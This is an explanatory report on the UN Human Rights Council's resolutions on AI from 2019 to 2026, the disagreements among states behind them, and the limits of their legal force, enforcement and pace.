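# Criticism of the UN Human Rights Council's work on AI, and the divisions among states behind it

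## What has the Human Rights Council done about AI?

The United Nations Human Rights Council (the Council) is a body of 47 elected member states that meets in Geneva to debate and adopt resolutions on human rights. Its work on AI so far consists of resolutions and the studies they order. Between 2019 and 2025 it adopted four resolutions on digital technology in general, and AI became a main subject only in the 2023 one. On 6 October 2026 it adopted resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution about AI alone. In it, the Council lists the rights that AI systems can help or harm, asks governments to take those effects into account when they regulate, and backs developing countries' demand for a larger share in the technology and in decisions about it.

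### How the Council works

The UN General Assembly, in which all UN members sit, created the Council in 2006 through resolution 60/251, according to CIVICUS's *Key highlights*. The Assembly elects the members for three-year terms and divides the seats by region: 13 for Africa, 13 for Asia and the Pacific, 8 for Latin America and the Caribbean, 7 for Western Europe and a few other states, and 6 for Eastern Europe. African and Asian states together hold a majority of the seats, but they often don't vote together. Every other UN member can take part as an observer, and observers can speak, negotiate and sponsor drafts but cannot vote.

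A resolution begins with a core group, the few states that write the draft and lead the negotiations. They hold informal meetings where other governments object to phrases and propose new ones, then formally submit ("table") the text. Negotiations can be slow. A 2025 resolution on new technologies and human rights defenders (people who work to protect the rights of others) took 12 informal sessions, according to *HRC58*, an account by the Geneva-based International Service for Human Rights (ISHR). Some states still proposed amendments to weaken the tabled text before the Council adopted it without a vote.

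The UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025) illustrates the last stage, which takes place in public. Uruguay, an observer, introduced a draft to extend the mandate of the independent expert on violence and discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. The Council's president announced that eight more states had joined the sponsors and that the mandate would cost $2,155,800. Members made statements, and Kuwait, speaking for the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, asked for a vote. The draft passed by 29 votes to 15, with 3 abstentions.

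If no member asks for a vote, the president declares the text adopted. Diplomats call this consensus, though some states may still disagree. A government that objects but does not want to force a vote can dissociate itself by declaring that it does not join the consensus. China and India did this in 2023. Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* describes dissociation as a stance for countries that have reservations but don't want to "rock the boat".

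A Council resolution is a recommendation, whether or not it was put to a vote, and creates no new legal obligation for the states that support it. The treaties that the resolutions cite do bind the states that ratified them. The main ones are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects rights including privacy and free expression, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers areas such as health, education and work. In much of its writing on AI, the Council reminds governments that these existing duties still apply when they use the technology.

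Companies are not parties to those treaties, so the Council relies on the UN Guiding Principles for them, a non-binding standard it endorsed in 2011. The Principles set out states' duties and companies' responsibilities where business affects human rights. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products through a business partner, even if it did not contribute to that harm. For example, an AI developer would have to pay attention to how a client uses its model to screen job applicants.

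The Council has more direct influence over the UN's own staff and experts. It can request reports from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which Volker Türk heads, and from its Advisory Committee, 18 experts who serve as its think tank. It also appoints the independent experts known as special procedures, who report on a theme or a country. But in June 2025 Türk wrote to the Council's president that OHCHR could not deliver certain activities the Council had ordered for 2025 or 2026, because of the UN's financial crisis. The Council responded with a decision expressing its concern, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session* (2025).

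### From digital technology to AI, 2019 to 2025

The four earlier resolutions are all titled *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*. The figure before the slash in each resolution number identifies the Council session.

The Council adopted resolution 41/11 without a vote in 2019. The short text does not mention AI, and its main premise is that governments did not yet fully understand how rapid technological change would affect human rights. The Council scheduled a panel discussion and asked the Advisory Committee for a report, funded from existing resources, on the effects of new technologies and on gaps in the UN's response.

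Resolution 47/23 (2021) does not mention AI either. It added a list of rights at risk, including privacy, non-discrimination and peaceful assembly, and concerns about disinformation and about internet shutdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Council ordered two expert consultations with reports from OHCHR, one on how technical standards bodies deal with human rights and the other on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies. It adopted the resolution by a vote of 44 to 0, with three abstentions.

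AI arrived with resolution 53/29 (2023), which Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea drafted. Global Partners Digital's *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023), an assessment by an advocacy group that followed the negotiations, describes the change as a move from diagnosis to substance. That seems fair. The third operative paragraph goes through the whole life of an AI system, from design to use, and covers:

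- safety, impact assessments, human oversight and legal responsibility for harm
- discrimination, including checks of training data for bias
- transparency, and explanations of decisions that AI supports
- the collection, sharing and deletion of data
- the capacity of states to oversee AI and enforce their rules
- research on preventing disinformation and hate speech

The wording is softer than the list suggests. The Council highlights "the importance of the need to respect, protect and promote human rights" and asks for "particular attention" to the items, which a government could not easily breach. In the preamble, it says more bluntly that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights", but it does not name applications that states should ban.

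The Council's requests to OHCHR were more specific. It asked for a report mapping what the UN human rights bodies had already said about digital technology, including AI, and identifying the gaps. It also asked for another consultation and report on technology companies, this time including their AI work, and for the High Commissioner to expand the office's capacity to advise governments that request help.

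The Council had also encouraged states to discuss how it could handle technology better. In February 2024 its president appointed co-facilitators to lead talks on AI, data and the digital divide (the gap between people with and without good access to technology). By July they were meeting governments, other international organisations, companies and civil society, according to the Council's *New Technologies, Data, Artificial Intelligence (A.I.), and the Digital Divide* (2024).

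The Council renewed the series with resolution 59/11 (2025), again without a vote. The draft had 40 sponsors, 32 of them European, and reaffirmed that people have the same rights online as offline. The following June, OHCHR published a study of what international human rights law requires of states at each stage of an AI system's life. The study treats human rights due diligence as the foundation, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Due diligence means continually finding, preventing and answering for the harm that an activity may do to people's rights.

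The Council has also taken up AI in its work on other subjects. Under resolution 57/5, for example, the Advisory Committee is preparing a study of how AI systems affect good governance. South Centre's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Good Governance* (2026) is one of the submissions to that study.

### Resolution 63/15

The core group behind the 2026 resolution was Algeria, Austria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, according to a statement from Bangladesh's mission in Geneva reported in Bengali by bdnews24.com (2026). Bangladesh led the group and presented the draft at a pre-session meeting in August. Only Austria had also belonged to the 2023 core group.

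When the session opened on 7 September, Türk called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and to set up independent verification of its safety. He also said he would write to AI companies, urging them to reduce the risks of their increasingly powerful systems. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported that several countries were bringing competing proposals to the same session. A month later the Council adopted the Bangladeshi-led text without a vote.

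The international lawyer Yuval Shany gives the fullest account of the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. Shany counts 13 co-sponsors from four of the UN's regions. The resolution has a long preamble, which recalls earlier agreements and states the Council's concerns, and 23 operative paragraphs, which set out what the Council affirms, asks for or decides.

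Besides the two covenants and the Guiding Principles, the resolution's preamble cites the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members agreed to in 2024, and UNESCO's recommendations. It also refers to two newer UN efforts: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which had issued a preliminary report, and the 2026 Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Council is one of several UN forums on AI, and the drafters evidently wanted the others to pay attention to human rights.

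On the benefits, the Council names health, education, research, access to information and development. The rights it treats as at risk, some of them by implication, are:

- non-discrimination, including protection from discriminatory profiling
- privacy
- freedom of opinion and expression, including access to information
- participation in public affairs
- freedom from violence and harm
- decent conditions of work

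The preamble also covers damage to the environment, and therefore to the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. It lists children and victims of racism among the people AI may hurt most. It also raises concern about "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text for training models. Speakers of these languages may get worse service from the same system, or none.

In a joint statement included in ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the attention to economic and social rights and the environment, but wanted more on surveillance and freedom of assembly.

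The resolution's preamble says that human dignity and human agency should remain central to how people design, use and govern AI. It calls for transparency, explainability, accountability and "meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies". Explainability means that someone can give an understandable reason for what a system produced. A remedy is a way for a person whose rights a system has harmed to complain and obtain redress. Together, these principles would require a welfare office that uses AI, for example, to be able to explain a refusal, have an official who can overturn it, and offer an appeal. The resolution states only general principles and does not include this example.

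The Council also endorses due diligence and impact assessments as ways for states and businesses to find and deal with harm. Both were already in the 2023 text. For companies, the resolution therefore mostly applies the approach of the Guiding Principles to AI.

In the operative paragraphs, the Council first reaffirms that international law applies to the design, development, deployment, use and governance of AI. In Shany's reading, that may include human rights law, the law of armed conflict and the principles of the UN Charter. The Council then calls on states to consider effects on human rights when they write AI rules and to take appropriate measures against negative effects. The words "consider" and "appropriate" let each government decide how much to do. The resolution also asks that rules on AI take account of differences in national circumstances and capacity, that other states have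 a chance to participate in AI regulation, and that information about AI systems be accessible.

The new core group's influence is clearest in the provisions for developing countries. The Council calls for helping these countries build skills and institutions, sharing knowledge, transferring technology and providing access to open models, which users can run and adapt themselves. It wants developing countries to have "full, equal and meaningful participation" in international discussions of AI. It also acknowledges that countries and populations have adopted AI unevenly, and that both its development and the wealth from it are highly concentrated. In *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, an assessment for the International Commission of Jurists, Velez (2026) considers it a central point of the resolution that technical capacity should not end up with a few actors.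 On that view, who owns and controls AI is a human rights question, as is what any particular system does to the people it affects.

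## Where do states disagree?

States disagree over which rights should come first when the Council discusses AI, how tightly a government may control information and activists, whether one standard suits every country, and how much of AI the UN should govern. Adopting texts without a vote hides most of this disagreement. At its session in mid-2026, the Council adopted 25 of 28 texts by consensus, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). States had proposed 20 written amendments to those texts, but members voted down nine and the sponsors withdrew the other 11.

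A government that dislikes a text has little chance of changing it once the core group has tabled it. It has to win changes earlier, in the informal meetings, or object in a statement when the Council adopts the text. These statements are the best public guide to governments' positions, though some are very short.

Recorded votes show how many states support a text. The General Assembly passed resolution 80/215 by 174 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, split 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states taking part voted in favour. The totals don't explain why a state objected, but they give more detail than adoption without a vote.

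### China and India

China and India both dissociated themselves from resolution 53/29 in July 2023. China's representative told the Council that the text had some "controversial content", Manila Bulletin reported, but that phrase does not identify the paragraphs China disliked. *From China to AI*, The Wire's review of India's record at that session, connects India's choices to geopolitical and domestic concerns. Of the ten resolutions that went to a vote, India supported five and abstained on four.

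China gave fuller reasons on 7 July 2025, when the Council took up a text on civil society and then resolution 59/11. China refused to join the consensus on the civil society text, according to the Council's summary record. Its delegate, Song Changqing, said the draft overemphasised civil society's rights and did not adequately address its obligations. He also complained that it called on governments to remove lawful restrictions without explicitly saying that organisations should work within national law.

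Cuba's delegate read the same draft differently, saying that it did recognise national legislation as the framework for civil society, provided that the legislation was consistent with the UN Charter and international law. That condition is probably the main point of disagreement, because it allows other states and UN experts to ask whether a national law is acceptable, while China seems to have wanted national law to set the limit.

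On resolution 59/11, China's main complaint was about a planned meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society. Song said the paragraph on the meeting did not clearly reflect the Council's founding rules on the participation of non-governmental organisations. He also objected to language on which states had not reached consensus, but did not specify which language he meant. China still joined the consensus, citing the importance of the subject. The 2025 text dealt largely with meetings, a study and coordination between UN bodies, which I suspect China found easier to accept than the detailed list of AI safeguards in 53/29.

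China prefers to discuss economic, social and cultural rights, as its own initiatives show. At a planning meeting in August 2026, it spoke for a group that also included Bolivia, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa and said these rights "have long been denied the attention they deserve", according to the United Nations transcript, *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*. Applied to AI, that argument shifts attention from what governments do with the technology to who gets it and whether it improves schools and hospitals.

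On 5 October, the day before it adopted resolution 63/15, the Council adopted by consensus a resolution on accessibility that China had proposed on behalf of 47 countries. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, said its passage on AI called on countries to prioritise innovation, inclusiveness, openness, fairness, safety and security in digital technology, to make information and communications more accessible (*Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all*, from the state news agency Xinhua, in Global Times, 2026). Cuba and Egypt were among the states that spoke in support.

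Accessibility matters a great deal to disabled and older people, and it clearly attracts support. But a government that uses AI to monitor its critics would find little to object to in Jia's list.

### Russia's amendments

The dispute over activists and information became public in April 2025, with resolution 58/23 on human rights defenders and new technologies. In it, the Council calls on states not to use digital technology, spyware or AI in ways incompatible with their human rights obligations. The Council also lists government-sponsored hacking, unlawful surveillance and internet shutdowns among the dangers defenders face.

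Forum Menschenrechte's *Beobachtungen zur 58. Tagung des UN-Menschenrechtsrates* (2025), a report by an observer for a German network of human rights groups, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Some delegations questioned even the term "human rights defenders", 26 years after the General Assembly had adopted a declaration on them. Russia, backed by China, proposed three amendments to the resolution. The observer, a critic of the amendments, thought they would have justified, among other things, criminalising defenders in some circumstances. Members rejected all three by large majorities. The Council then adopted the resolution without a vote, and China and several other states dissociated themselves from it.

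China also wrote an amendment with Russia, numbered L.34 and dated 1 April, according to a UN Human Rights Council catalogue entry. Forum Menschenrechte mentions a fourth amendment that never reached a vote, and the agenda in the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 58th meeting* (2025) lists only L.35, L.36 and L.37. China and Russia therefore probably withdrew L.34.

Russia did all this without a seat on the Council, from which it had been excluded. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, told the same session that Russia still considered the Council the most important international human rights body and, unlike the United States, would keep participating actively.

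### The United States

The US position has changed more than any other described here. In 2023 its ambassador, Michele Taylor, called resolution 53/29 a step forward for the Council and praised it for recognising both AI's harms and its benefits. In March 2024 the US led the General Assembly's resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, and more than 120 other states backed it, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). It also highlighted respect for human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI, which is close to what the Council said in resolution 63/15.

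Less than a year later, President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the Council and stop funding it, three weeks before the Council's spring 2025 session. The order's stated reason was that the Council had let human rights abusers use it to shield themselves from scrutiny.

That objection is about the Council as a forum, not about AI, so the withdrawal alone is weak evidence of what the US now thinks about AI and human rights. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, an analysis from the civil society alliance CIVICUS, describes the US as "actively undermining multilateral cooperation". This is an advocacy group's judgement of US policy in general, but it fits the US retreat from a process it had recently led.

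The Netherlands, Chile, Kyrgyzstan and Albania responded to the withdrawal with a joint statement supporting the Council's mandate. More than 70 states signed it. Forum Menschenrechte's observer found that number too small to be reassuring, since the UN has 193 members.

### European Union states

EU governments are many of the sponsors of resolutions on technology and civil freedoms. All 27 sponsored the UN Human Rights Council's revised draft *Human rights defenders and new and emerging technologies* (2025). Twenty were among the 40 original sponsors of resolution 59/11, according to the list in the Council's draft. In July 2025 Spain, speaking for the EU states on the Council, said that unjustified restrictions on civil society organisations threatened democracy and the rule of law. Britain, which is outside the EU, took a similar position in 2023, when its ambassador spoke of technology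 that curtails expression, association and peaceful assembly.

In the debate on resolution 59/11, Czechia welcomed the call for governments and others to refrain from AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Germany was more concerned with coordination. It praised the sponsors for trying to keep costs down and wanted the Council to avoid duplicating existing work.

Far fewer EU states put their names to resolution 63/15. Austria and Greece were the only EU members of its core group, and the Institute for Ethics in AI counts 13 co-sponsors. If that count includes the whole core group, six of the 13 were developing countries or Gulf states, so at most seven were EU members. A state can support a text without sponsoring it, and the EU's members on the Council let this one pass without a vote. Still, EU states seem to have been less enthusiastic about a text that gives so much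 space to technology transfer than about one on the surveillance of activists. Some governments may also have thought the Council already had a resolution on the subject.

At the August planning meeting, South Korea spoke for the core group behind the older series on digital technology, a group that includes Austria and Denmark. The group planned only a joint statement for the coming session, which Korea said would stress coherence across the Council's work and the effective use of existing processes. Korea did not mention the new AI draft, which Bangladesh had announced a few minutes earlier, and the UN's shortage of money was reason enough to avoid new projects. But a second group was about to start separate work on much the same subject, and Korea's remark seems to be at least partly about that overlap.

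### The developing countries behind resolution 63/15

Bangladesh told the August meeting that its group approached AI "first and foremost" in terms of its potential for human rights, sustainable development and innovation. It then raised the risks, singling out systems that influence decisions about individuals. It wanted international cooperation, capacity-building and meaningful participation to be integral to the discussion. Egypt, another member of the group, also put the benefits first and said AI's development and use should remain consistent with existing human rights law.

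The final resolution largely gave them this, including the provisions on technology transfer and access to open models. In a press release reported by bdnews24.com, Bangladesh's mission called the adoption an important milestone and the approach balanced, forward-looking and centred on human rights. States often use the word "balanced" in these debates, but they disagree about which texts it describes. Spain used it to praise the civil society text, which China rejected for its "imbalance".

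The request that AI rules take account of national contexts and capacities could help countries with few technical experts, which cannot run the kind of regulator that a rich country can. A rule that ignores this will probably go unenforced. But a government that is able to protect people's rights and would prefer not to could also use the request as an excuse. The Council reaffirms in the same resolution that international law applies to AI, which should limit this use, but it does not explain how to distinguish such a government from one that lacks the capacity.

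These states do not oppose binding rules in general. At the August meeting Uganda, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, pressed for the completion of a covenant on the right to development, which would be binding. On AI, Bangladesh asked for much less, saying its initiative was not intended to duplicate existing processes or create parallel mechanisms.

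Other developing countries have different priorities. Brazil, a sponsor of the older series, warned in July 2025 about the unregulated use of technology in elections, the rise of extremist and xenophobic movements, and disinformation that spreads hatred of vulnerable groups. It wanted states to discuss regulation within the UN system. Chile stressed the responsibilities of companies and violence against women through technology. Egypt works with Austria and Greece on AI and with China on economic and social rights, so several of the most active governments do not fit a simple division between the West and the rest.

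### Has disagreement weakened the texts?

The best evidence of dilution comes from the resolution on human rights defenders. In a joint statement published by ISHR, civil society groups regretted that negotiators had removed a reference to transnational repression, meaning a government's pursuit of its critics abroad. The removal matters because experts and later resolutions can build more easily on an agreed term. Yet part of the substance survived. Forum Menschenrechte notes that the Council still criticises the use of technology for abusive surveillance or to disrupt communications, including across borders.

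ISHR also criticised the text for failing to address the particular risks that child defenders face, or to reaffirm commitments to protect them that states had already made in the General Assembly. These omissions are harder to blame on a particular opponent. The civil society groups nevertheless welcomed the resolution as substantive and said it covered new ground. The resolution lost some wording over twelve rounds of negotiation, but the Council kept the call on states not to use AI in breach of their obligations.

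Resolution 59/11 reflects a smaller concession, or at least a disappointment for Czechia, which welcomed the reference to a human rights-based approach "at least in the preamble". That wording implies that Czechia had wanted the phrase in the operative paragraphs. The summary record mentions no change to the draft on the day of adoption, so any bargaining over the phrase had finished by then.

In 2023, by contrast, the sponsors of resolution 53/29 expanded the text, according to Global Partners Digital. China and India would not endorse some of its provisions, but neither asked for a vote, so the sponsors could keep those provisions and still have the resolution adopted by consensus.

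Much of the caution in resolution 63/15 predates the negotiations. Bangladesh had already promised in August to seek a text that the Council could adopt by consensus. The UN Human Rights Council's *63rd regular session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) lists Algeria, Austria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Kuwait and Nepal as organisers of the informal consultations on 18 September. Greece and Guyana are not listed and probably joined the core group later. The sponsors were gathering support across regions for a text that they had designed from the start to avoid a dispute. The effect of divisions among states is therefore hard to measure, because the drafts don't show provisions that nobody proposed.

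## Do the resolutions change anything?

The Council's resolutions on AI have influenced other UN documents, but there is little evidence so far that they have changed national laws or what companies do. Critics mostly blame the resolutions' lack of legal force. Weak enforcement and slow procedures would limit their effect even if they were binding.

### Legal force

A government that joined the consensus on resolution 63/15 in October could ignore it without breaking any law. The resolution's wording is so loose that it would also be hard to show that the government had ignored it.

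Yuval Shany, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomes the resolution but says it "falls short in several ways". Shany had already argued for a more ambitious measure, an international bill setting out people's rights in relation to AI, in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025). The civil society groups in ISHR's joint statement wanted stronger language on how AI adds to the harms that historically marginalised groups face. Their concern with the wording suggests they think a resolution can have some effect.

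Defenders of non-binding texts usually argue that they help to interpret binding treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which dates from 1966, protects privacy but does not mention facial recognition. Once the Council has agreed by consensus that existing law covers AI, a government will find it harder to argue that the technology falls outside the covenant. Lawyers can cite the resolution to a court, or to the UN committee that monitors the covenant, though neither has to follow it.

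Court rulings show that binding law can already reach AI. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, one of the Council's independent expert groups, cites a series of rulings on automated systems. They include a 2023 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights against Russia over the use of facial recognition on a protester, and an EU court's ruling the same year on automated credit scoring. These rulings are weaker evidence that the resolutions change anything, because the judges were applying a treaty and a data protection law that existed independently of the resolutions.

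Another defence is that later texts borrow from the Council's. In one documented example within the UN, the Council ordered a report on human rights and technical standards in 2021, which OHCHR delivered in 2023. That December, the UN General Assembly's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* cited both the report and the Guiding Principles, though that resolution is not binding either.

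The Council may also have borrowed an idea from the Assembly. In March 2024 the Assembly called on states and others to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Sixteen months later, Czechia welcomed a very similar call in the Council's resolution 59/11.

No clear case is known of a binding AI law that took its wording from a Council resolution. The Working Group describes several laws with human rights provisions, including the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Framework Act and a 2023 change to Portugal's Labour Code, but doesn't trace them to the Council. The Council appointed the group's expert members, so they had good reason to mention a connection if they knew of one. The EU's requirement that some users of AI assess its effects on fundamental rights resembles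 what the Council recommends, but both could have drawn on older ideas about due diligence.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, has gone further with the first legally binding international agreement on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. But it binds only the states that ratify it, and it has exemptions for national security and defence. Each state can also decide how far, if at all, to apply the agreement's measures to companies that are not acting for a public authority.

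### Enforcement

Suppose police in some country use AI to track protesters, against the Council's recommendations. One of the Council's special rapporteurs can write to the government to ask for an explanation, and later publish the letter with any reply. The government does not have to reply, and the rapporteur can visit only if the government agrees. A UN funding shortage also currently limits each expert to about one country visit a year, according to the United Nations transcript of the August 2026 planning meeting.

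The protesters could also turn to the Council's complaint procedure, which handles allegations of gross violations confidentially. In 2026 the Council closed a case against Tajikistan, the first country it had considered in plenary under this procedure since 2014. It did not disclose the outcome. In a joint statement, ISHR asks for at least a simplified version of the outcome, since a secret result puts little public pressure on a government.

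In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), other states examine each UN member's record every few years and make recommendations, and the country under review says which ones it supports. A country could support a recommendation on police use of AI and then do nothing about it until the next review, when other states can raise it again.

Even that depends on the country taking part, and the United States and Nicaragua have persistently failed to cooperate with the current cycle, which ends in 2027. The Council has adopted decisions on both cases, and the civil society groups want a dedicated debate. The US absence matters particularly for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and a review would let other governments publicly question the US government about its rules for these companies.

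The Council's investigations are its most forceful response to abuses. At the session that produced resolution 63/15, it renewed mandates to investigate or monitor the situations in Russia, Sudan and Venezuela. Velez defends this work by arguing that justice may come only years after a crisis, when victims will need a record of what happened. That seems right for war crimes and mass repression. A record offers less to someone who has lost a welfare payment because of a biased algorithm, and the Council is unlikely to investigate such a case.

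The Council has even less influence over companies. Its experts can write to them, as Volker Türk has said he will, and can recommend better conduct. But the Council cannot inspect a model, fine its developer or order anyone to withdraw it. Under the Guiding Principles, governments are responsible for regulating companies, so the Council struggles to hold companies to its standards largely because it cannot make governments enforce them.

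The best reply is that the Council was not set up as a regulator, and its experts and OHCHR can still give governments guidance detailed enough to be useful. That claim can be checked against two recent reports.

OHCHR published the first, a study of human rights due diligence for AI, on 18 June 2026. The study covers harms to groups and harms that build up over time, as well as harms to individuals. An invented example shows why this matters. If a welfare system wrongly rejects a small share of claims, and most of the victims belong to one minority, each of them sees only their own refusal. The pattern appears when someone checks the results for the whole group. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, OHCHR asks governments to:

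- require impact assessments throughout a system's life, with independent audits and monitoring of how it works in practice
- keep public registers of the AI systems that public bodies use, and publish the assessments
- let people contest decisions made with AI and have a human review them
- remove legal barriers to justice, such as excessive claims of trade secrecy
- give regulators powers to investigate companies and to demand independent audits of high-risk systems
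- refrain from using AI, or prohibit it, where they cannot reduce serious risks enough

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wrote the other report, in May 2025, for governments and companies that buy and use AI but do not develop it. The group received more than 75 written submissions and made 15 recommendations to states and 12 to businesses. It recommends that states shift the burden of proof for AI-related harm to the businesses and public authorities involved. A person may not know that an AI system was used in a decision, let alone be able to prove that it caused the harm. The Working Group also wants states to require public registration of AI systems in both private and public use. It found that the bodies people can complain to often lack resources and enforcement powers.

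Neither report is legally binding. Where OHCHR explains what a treaty already requires, the treaty itself binds the states that ratified it, so a government that uses a discriminatory system may be in breach. Other recommendations go beyond clear existing law. For instance, a country probably does not violate any treaty merely by lacking a public register of AI systems.

Governments can make some of this advice enforceable by writing it into their contracts when they buy AI systems. Chile has issued standard tender wording that asks suppliers for statistical measures of fairness, additional data protection and analyses of bias. The Working Group presents this wording as existing good practice, so it is not evidence that the report had an effect. But another government could copy it without waiting for a treaty.

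To use detailed advice on buying AI, a government would need staff who can judge suppliers' answers. The Working Group found that public buyers have little time or space to question vendors' claims, and that a few large companies design and develop most of the systems on offer. The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells concludes in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that AI in the public sector cannot be regulated effectively without enough state capacity. This is a serious objection to relying on detailed advice, since the governments that most need it may be the least able to use it. It also supports the developing countries' case for help with skills and institutions.

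Some governments can avoid scrutiny even when they have the staff. The Working Group says authorities are deploying AI in defence and intelligence with little or no transparency. Even the EU's AI Act exempts law enforcement and migration authorities from publishing details of their high-risk systems in the public database.

### Pace

The Council renewed its main series of resolutions on digital technology every two years from 2019 to 2025. It usually set deadlines of one or two years for the reports it ordered.

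| Resolution | Report ordered | Session at which it was due | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41/11 (July 2019) | New technologies and gaps in the UN's response | mid-2021 | 2 years |
| 47/23 (July 2021) | Technology companies and the Guiding Principles | mid-2022 | 1 year |
| 47/23 (July 2021) | Technical standards | mid-2023 | 2 years |
| 53/29 (July 2023) | Map of UN human rights work on technology | mid-2024 | 1 year |
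| 58/23 (April 2025) | Digital risks to human rights defenders | September 2026 | 17 months |

The last of these intervals allowed time for consultation in several regions. WACC, an organisation that promotes communication rights, notes that the Council also told OHCHR to hold three regional workshops on the risks to defenders. A report prepared without this consultation would probably be worse.

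The final documents can take even longer. OHCHR (2023) dated its report on technical standards 18 September, two months after the session for which the Council had ordered it. OHCHR said it submitted the report late to include the most recent information. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the order and that date. The official version of the mapping report, reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 HRC Study Guide* (2025), is dated 20 August 2024, more than five weeks after its session closed. Delegates may have worked from earlier versions. OHCHR first released the 2026 due diligence study as an advance unedited text, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

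In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI's time horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Two years contain about 6.7 such doublings, so if the rate held, the time horizon would be about 100 times as long at the end of a two-year wait for a report as at the start.

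This is only a rough comparison. The rate may not hold, and METR's recent figures imply somewhat slower growth of roughly fiftyfold over two years, based on a rise in the time horizon from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. The later figure also comes from new and harder tasks. More importantly, skill at software is not a measure of harm to human rights, because a simple scoring program can wrongly cut off a family's benefits and a far more capable model may harm nobody.

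The Council's defenders can also say that principles go out of date more slowly than technology. A ban on discrimination does not need an update whenever a model improves, and most of the safeguards that the Council listed in 2023 still make sense. Practical guidance is more likely to go out of date. The Working Group's report of May 2025 deals mostly with "narrow" AI, systems built for specific tasks or fields. By late 2026 a government might be buying a general-purpose agent that can work on many kinds of tasks for hours. The report's advice on contracts and registers would still apply, but it would be less helpful for a system whose uses nobody can list in advance.

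### The cash shortage

The UN's lack of money has added to these delays. In August 2026 the Deputy High Commissioner, Awa Dabo, told the Council that OHCHR's approved regular budget had fallen about 10%, from $246.47 million in 2025 to $221.19 million in 2026. OHCHR had received only around 80% of the 2026 budget by then, according to the United Nations transcript. The money was also arriving in instalments, which made it hard to plan work or hire staff.

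Dabo expected several reports for the September session to arrive late and unedited. OHCHR had also been unable to organise the August meeting of the working group that examines complaints, or the Advisory Committee's August session. Losing that session could delay the Committee's study of AI and good governance. Some consultations had moved online, often in a single language, which Dabo said made wide participation harder.

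The Council has had to hold at least 10% fewer meetings than in 2024. For the September session, it limited speakers in general debates to 90 seconds. It also capped its discussions with independent experts at 90 minutes, with 15 for the experts and 15 for non-governmental organisations. Civil society groups say in ISHR's statement that efficiency measures have already cut reporting and resources for about a quarter of the experts who work on a theme.

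States could save some money by merging overlapping work, and Dabo praised their efforts to do so. OHCHR has a database that helps states find duplication among the Council's mandates, but the cash shortage has kept the office from finishing it.

If governments paid their UN dues in full and on time, OHCHR could hire staff, hold the cancelled meetings and deliver more reports on schedule. The two-year gaps would remain, because states chose them before the current crisis. States can also move faster, as they did when the Council adopted resolution 63/15 only six weeks after Bangladesh announced it.

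## Does a human rights approach reach the risks of advanced AI?

A human rights approach only partly covers the severe risks from highly capable AI, including people losing control of it or misusing it on a large scale. Human rights law requires governments to protect people's lives against foreseeable threats, which can include dangerous AI systems. But the law does not specify which AI capabilities are too dangerous or how to test for them, and most of the Council's procedures respond to harm that has already happened. Rights groups mostly criticise the Council for other omissions, especially on surveillance.

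### What rights groups want added

In a joint statement published by ISHR, civil society groups said resolution 63/15 contained too little on surveillance, freedom of assembly and marginalised groups. They also asked the core group to address AI's environmental harms more fully in future.

The best reply to criticism about surveillance is that the Council deals with it in other resolutions and reports. According to ARTICLE 19 (2025), an organisation that defends free expression, resolution 58/23 on human rights defenders was the first UN resolution to call on governments to ensure that nobody uses facial recognition and similar technology for mass surveillance. In June 2026 Gina Romero, the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, gave the Council a report on how digital surveillance discourages people from using those rights (summarised in Ghosh's *On the State's Radar*,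 2026). Civil society groups also noted new language on AI and surveillance in that session's resolution on freedom of expression (ISHR's *HRC62*). In November, states at the General Assembly adopted a Norwegian-led text on defenders and emerging technologies (ISHR's *UNGA81*, 2026).

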